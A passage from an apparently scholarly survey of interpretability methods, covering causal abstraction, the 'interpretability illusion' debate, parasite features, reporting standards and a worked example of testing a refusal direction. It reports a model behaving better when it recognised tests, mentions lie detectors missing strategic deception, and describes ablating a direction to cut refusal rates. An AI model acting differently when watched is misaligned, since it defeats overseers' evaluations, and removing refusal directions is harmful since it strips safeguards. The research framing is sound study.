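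The choice of map also affects what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues, who include Jacqueline Harding, use her three criteria for representation to argue that an internal state can get its content from its role in an algorithm. If loose maps let a network implement too many algorithms, its states will also represent too many things. Even with a strict map, it is hard to say when a network has made an error. Suppose an adding network treats 7 + 8 as 14. Ordinary addition describes the network almost perfectly, and by that description its intermediate state misrepresents the sum. But an algorithm with the mistake built in describes the network even better, and it makes the state correct. To say the network made an error, one must prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be worth the loss of accuracy because simple algorithms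 tend to predict more.

This reply makes the test harder to pass but doesn't set a standard, because someone still has to decide how different the new inputs must be. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between kinds of systems and tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead builds a restriction into its definition of a representation, which uses causal abstraction but allows only linear maps that never magnify a difference between activations.

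### The interpretability illusion

Linear maps have a problem of their own, which researchers found before the theorem. An intervention can change the output in the predicted way through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and illustrated it with a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden units are *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The output ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Here the base is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 5:

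| What the researcher copies from the source | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher changes the activations only along the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ rise together, an operation called subspace patching. Their sum has to rise from 1 to 5 while their difference stays at 1, so each unit rises by 2. The output is 5, the same as if the researcher had copied *h*₃. But the information came from a unit that the output ignores, and it changed the output through a unit that is always 0 in normal runs.

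Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one layer's neurons, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

| What they patched | In the layer's neurons | In the main stream of activations |
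|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| all the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

(Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name. The negative figure means that the patch slightly strengthened the preference for the right one.)

Most of the effect of the direction in the layer's neurons depended on a part of it that cannot normally affect the output. This was not true of the direction in the main stream, to which every layer adds its results, and Makelov and colleagues present that direction as a success. They also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an effect stronger than 46.7%.

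### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that don't affect later steps, so a good representation will often lie partly in those directions. Their example was *h*₃, which everyone accepts as the real route in the copying network. When they removed the part of the *h*₃ direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch kept only 20% of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

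The 20% figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it afterward. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and with that length restored, the patch gives 5 again. But the suspicious *h*₁ + *h*₂ direction also gives 5 under this check, so the check cannot separate good directions from bad ones in such a small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later steps use hundreds of dimensions of the layer's output and the two learned directions gave very different results.

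The reply's other argument about the toy network is stronger. One can describe the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, where the *h*₁ + *h*₂ direction contributes +*x*, the *h*₁ − *h*₂ direction contributes −*x*, and *h*₃ contributes +*x*. By that description, the patch found a real copy of the input that another part of the network normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy example depend partly on how one describes the hidden layer, but they find it implausible that real networks would contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every layer between two communicating parts.

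Wu and colleagues also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak. The direction in the layer's neurons changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely determines an answer alone, so removing almost half of the preference is a large effect. The two sides largely agreed on the practical lesson. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the illusion paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

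Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure the problem without settling what to call it. They compare the effect of a learned patch with the effect of patching all the activations at the same place, which requires no learning. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the full patch. A learned patch can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way. In the copying network, patching *h*₁ + *h*₂ adds 4 to the output, patching *h*₁ − *h*₂ subtracts 4, and patching both units changes nothing.

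Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions of this kind. On one benchmark, its typical score was two to three times that of patching everything. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect the network itself produces. By this measure, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues call a success has a somewhat inflated score, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

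### Parasite features

In the illusion, a patch works through activations that the network does not normally produce. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can also connect two unrelated directions that the network normally uses. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and the other changes the output. If the inputs form sufficiently clear groups along the first direction, some linear map can use it to push activations along the second. The proof magnifies the difference between the groups until it is large enough to change the output. Banning such magnification would block this construction, but the paper also proves a version for rotations, which magnify nothing, under stricter conditions.

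To demonstrate this, the researchers tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a direction in Pythia-1B that passed the intervention test for this rule's intermediate variable on new sentences. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely.

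Nobody would believe that result, but in their other case they tested an idea that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. The test had failed on Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but it succeeded with the slightly more flexible maps. However, when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to add, though not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

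### What positive and negative results support

A positive result on an interchange test shows that a researcher can control the output in the way the algorithm predicts, on inputs like those tested. It does not show that the network uses the same states for the same purpose when nobody intervenes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that exact agreement under interventions does not, on its own, show where in the network each variable is.

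How much a successful intervention shows depends on how the researchers found the direction they edited. In the Othello-GPT experiments, the directions came from probes, so the effect of edits on the predicted moves was separate evidence. Distributed alignment search chooses a direction for its effect on the output, so it is less surprising that editing it has that effect. A positive result is stronger evidence if an untrained network fails the same test, if the map works on clearly different inputs, and if deleting the states harms the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

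A negative result usually shows only that one kind of map, at one place in the network, did not produce the predicted effect. The network may encode the variable in a form that the map cannot capture, or hold a second copy elsewhere. Training may also fail to find a suitable map even if one exists. A negative result is conclusive when the activations lack the necessary information, as when the adding network could not distinguish 1, 2, 3 from 2, 1, 3. Patching all the activations at one place avoids the choice of map, but if the patch has no effect, it could still be because two contributions cancel out.

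Tests for a representation of the carry in Llama's addition gave a negative result with rotations and a probably spurious positive result with the more flexible maps. Llama adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it must handle carrying somehow, but neither result shows whether it has an internal state that represents the carry.

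## One definition or several, and what papers should report

Better experiments cannot settle what "represents" ought to mean, and researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some want one definition for the whole field, so that results from different papers can be combined. Others think that different projects need different concepts, and that each paper should make clear which one it uses. A third group judges methods by whether they work and cares little what the result is called. Under a reporting scheme from February 2026, each paper would state exactly what it measured.

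### The case for one definition

With a shared definition, a reader could compare two results without first working out what each paper meant. The clearest attempt at one concerns "mechanistic interpretability", a common name for research into how networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by the kind of explanation researchers look for, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists four conditions for such an explanation. It must be about the network itself rather than, for example, the procedure for sampling text from it. It must also refer to real entities inside the network, make testable predictions and trace a step-by-step chain of causes, so a probe result alone does not qualify, even if the probe is accurate.

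Researchers currently use "mechanistic" much more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings:

- research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
- research by the community that grew up around the term
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, published from 2020, to distinguish it from methods that highlight the pixels an output is most sensitive to. The community that formed around this work then moved to language models, which other researchers had been probing and intervening on for years. The two groups' methods overlapped so much that "mechanistic" came to indicate who had done the work. In a 2024 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, Jacob Andreas guessed that the difference was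 mainly one of "the authors' social network".

A definition strict enough to settle disputes also excludes work that most people want to keep. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that some researchers would require a complete causal path from input to output. That would rule out most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed "A" earlier. Induction heads account for that step, but not for how the model recognises the repeating pattern. The four conditions have a different weakness because they require "real entities" but don't specify whether a direction in activation space is one.

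Even a single work may not keep to one definition. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes the literature for using "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. It says mechanistic analysis must examine a model's internals and use interventions to support causal claims. Probing without interventions does not meet the second requirement. But a later definition in the same survey requires only examining internal computations in relation to behaviour, which a probing study could do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic.

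### The case for several definitions

Baker and colleagues don't look for a single definition of representation, because a concept that suits one project can be useless for another. Suppose a rat in a maze has an internal state that records the texture of the walls. The texture doesn't help the rat find food, but it would help it find a place to climb out. If a representation has to be useful, this state becomes a representation only when the rat switches from looking for food to trying to escape. That definition is reasonable for explaining the rat's behaviour, but inconvenient for cataloguing what its brain records, because the catalogue would change with the rat's goal. A researcher who studies imagination needs yet another concept, since a thought about a unicorn can't carry information about an actual unicorn.

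Williams and colleagues also argue that the best way to divide a network into parts may depend on the aim, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Interpretability researchers often assume that there is one correct division. Biologists work without this assumption. Some treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while others treat it as a mechanism made of ion channels opening and closing.

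However, naming a concept does not make results comparable. Two papers on Othello-GPT could both define "representation" as usable information and still reach different conclusions because one probes for black and white discs and the other for "mine" and "yours". Accepting several concepts also lets a researcher whose network fails a strict test switch to a looser concept and report a success, unless the researcher committed to a concept before the experiment.

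### The case for setting the words aside

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that their new approach no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability, and add, "Semantics are unimportant here." They were talking about the name of their field, but the approach also makes the exact meaning of words like "represents" matter less, because researchers judge a method by its results on a proxy task. They can score this task on today's models, and they choose it because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as making future AI systems safe.

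Their best argument is their own experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each unit would stand for something a person could recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made the reconstructions more accurate without knowing how useful the improvement was. They learned more when they tested whether probes built on these units would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

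They also cite Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Without having to define "awareness" of tests, researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

But what the 8% means does depend on what the direction represents. If the direction also represented something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad conduct instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. They doubt it happened here but say researchers should check for it, which requires finding out what else the direction represents.

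Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Their recommendation to look for such gaps regularly is good advice, but following it means asking again what a method has found.

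### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues propose that papers describe their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data. They use three kinds of claim from the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of claim | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
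|---|---|---|---|
| association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | refusal is decodable from this layer | the model represents refusal here |
| intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | this is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
| counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, which change would have made it refuse? | this change would have produced a refusal in this run | the same change would work on other requests |

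Let *h* be the activations at a layer and *y* the outcome, with *y* = 1 for a refusal. An association means that knowing *h* changes the odds of refusal:

*P*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *P*(*y*)

An intervention compares the normal odds with

*P*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to *h̃* instead of waiting for them to take that value.

A probe on *h* can predict refusals well even if changing *h* has no effect on them. This can happen when something earlier in the network affects both *h* and the refusal. For example, an early layer might detect the word "bomb", which could change *h* and also trigger a refusal by a route that bypasses *h*.

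Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart for networks than for people. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. This seems to directly answer a counterfactual question about that activation alone. Joshi and colleagues think it usually isn't enough, because a counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed. Their point is more persuasive for claims about concepts, because to say what the network would have done if it had represented a request as harmless, a researcher has to decide whether its representation of the user would have changed too. Joshi and colleagues leave open when rerunning a transformer with altered activations gives a true counterfactual.

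### Estimand, intervention class and equivalence class

Knowing the kind of claim is not enough to repeat an experiment, so Joshi and colleagues ask for three further details. One is the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. This might be the accuracy with which a weighted sum of *h* predicts refusal on new requests, for a probe, or the change in the refusal rate, for an intervention. If a paper reports the probe's accuracy but discusses changes in the refusal rate, it is discussing a different quantity from the one it measured.

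The intervention class is the set of changes that a claim covers. Researchers can alter a network's prompt, activations or weights, or the units of a sparse autoencoder. They can delete a direction, replace its value with one from another run, or add a large multiple of it. Adding a direction at ten times its usual value can cause refusals even if deleting it makes no difference, so a claim about "intervening on the direction" is ambiguous.

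An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In the lamp network, the hypotheses "the output depends on *h*₁" and "the output depends on *h*₂" are in the same class if we have only probes, but setting *h*₁ to 0 distinguishes them.

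An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value. The effect of setting *h*₁ to 0 while the lamp is lit is not identifiable from probes, because the output would fall by 1 under one hypothesis and stay the same under the other. More probe data would not settle which is correct. The flexible alignment maps in the previous section caused the same problem for interventions, because one network could pass the test for many algorithms.

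### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues list common methods whose results researchers tend to overstate:

| Method | Common conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe | the model computes with this concept | a probe can decode the concept |
| sparse autoencoder | the units are the model's own concepts | the units are one of many sparse ways to reconstruct the activations |
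| automatic description of a unit | the unit stands for the concept described | the description predicts when the unit is active |
| circuit discovery (finding a set of components that carries out a task) | this is the mechanism for the task | removing the components changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| steering | the model has an internal variable for honesty | adding this direction changes behaviour |

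The third row is a particular trap, because automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure.

To find out how common such overstatement is, they examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated the strength of each paper's method and wording under human oversight. Of the 185 claims it could score, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supports. In 23 of those, the wording was two steps stronger than the method, typically because the paper described a probe result with a word like "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the wording.

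The percentage depends on the rater and on the rating conventions. When seven language models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The raters also ignored hedges such as "may encode", and treated "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although it may mean only "the circuit we found". Leaving out the cases that rested entirely on such conventions lowers the percentage to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were right.

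A larger problem is that the count depends on how "encodes" is defined. The raters were instructed to class it as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper that says "encodes" would therefore pass the checklist, yet the count would include its claim as two levels too strong. Their scheme works much better when a paper states the measured quantity than when a reader has to infer it from a verb.

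### Four kinds of "feature"

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish four things inside a network that interpretability researchers call a "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit. They themselves use the word for a subspace, which can span several directions.

Suppose that a layer with two neurons has to distinguish French, computer code and poetry. Training has given each kind of text its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The table shows the value of each neuron, and the value along each direction:

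| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French direction | Code direction | Poetry direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| code | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| poetry | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In this example, a feature is interpretable if its value is positive for only one kind of text. If features are neurons, the layer has two, and neither is interpretable because each is positive for two kinds of text. If features are directions that are each positive for one kind of text, the layer has three, and all are interpretable. A sparse autoencoder with six units might split French into recipes and news, and split the other two kinds of text the same way, which gives six features. A circuit for translating French might include only one feature. Four papers could therefore correctly report two, three, six and one features in the same layer.

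The number of features found with a sparse autoencoder is especially unstable. Williams and colleagues point out that it depends on the researchers' settings, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. One paper may report twice as many features as another only because its autoencoder was larger.

Defining features by the concepts they stand for leaves open what counts as a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This definition does not settle whether "dog" and "poodle" are two concepts or one concept and a special case of it, so a neuron that responds to both could count as responding to one concept or to several.

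### Rewriting "the model represents refusal"

Another laboratory can't test the claim "the model represents refusal" as written. A testable version would specify which activations represent refusal, what counts as a refusal, and which result would prove the claim wrong.

First, the paper names the model's exact version and the vehicle, which here is a direction in the model's activations. Researchers collect 500 harmful requests that the model refuses and 500 harmless ones that it answers. They average the layer 14 activations at the last token of each request, separately for the two sets, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They then scale the difference to length 1 to get the direction *v*. They publish *v*, the requests, and the rule for deciding whether an answer is a refusal.

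The requests used to produce *v* differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so *v* could stand for either. A claim of association therefore needs new requests for which harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as harmful ones that the model answers because of a misleading prompt and harmless ones that it refuses. The paper could claim that the value along *v* predicts refusal on these requests with an AUC of at least 0.90, and that averaged word vectors reach no more than 0.70.

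For the claim that the model uses this information, the intervention is to remove *v* from the activations *h* at layer 14, throughout the request and the answer. The estimand is the average change in the probability of refusal over new harmful requests *x*:

τ = 𝔼ₓ[ *P*(refusal | *x*, do(*h* := *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*)) − *P*(refusal | *x*) ]

If the model normally refuses 95% of these requests and the paper predicts at most 20% after the removal, τ should be −0.75 or lower. Removing a random direction should change the rate by less than 5 percentage points. The model's scores on ordinary tasks should also stay about the same, since a damaged model might stop refusing only because its output has become incoherent.

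To help separate refusal from harmfulness, researchers can also remove *v* and ask the model whether each request is harmful. If it still answers correctly but no longer refuses, *v* is probably not its only record of harmfulness. Other hypotheses would fit the same results, and the paper should list them. Another direction might have the same effect, *v* might combine refusal with a general reluctance to help, and later layers might contain a second route to refusal that these requests do not trigger.

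The restated claim could then read:

> In this version of the model, the direction *v* at layer 14 predicts refusal of single English requests with an AUC of at least 0.90, including harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. Removing *v* lowers the refusal rate on new harmful requests from about 95% to 20% or less, while removing random directions changes it by less than 5 percentage points. We do not claim that *v* is the only such direction, or that these results hold for other languages, longer conversations or other models.

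If a laboratory repeated the experiment and the model still refused 60% of the harmful requests, that result would be evidence against the second sentence, however the researchers define "represents".
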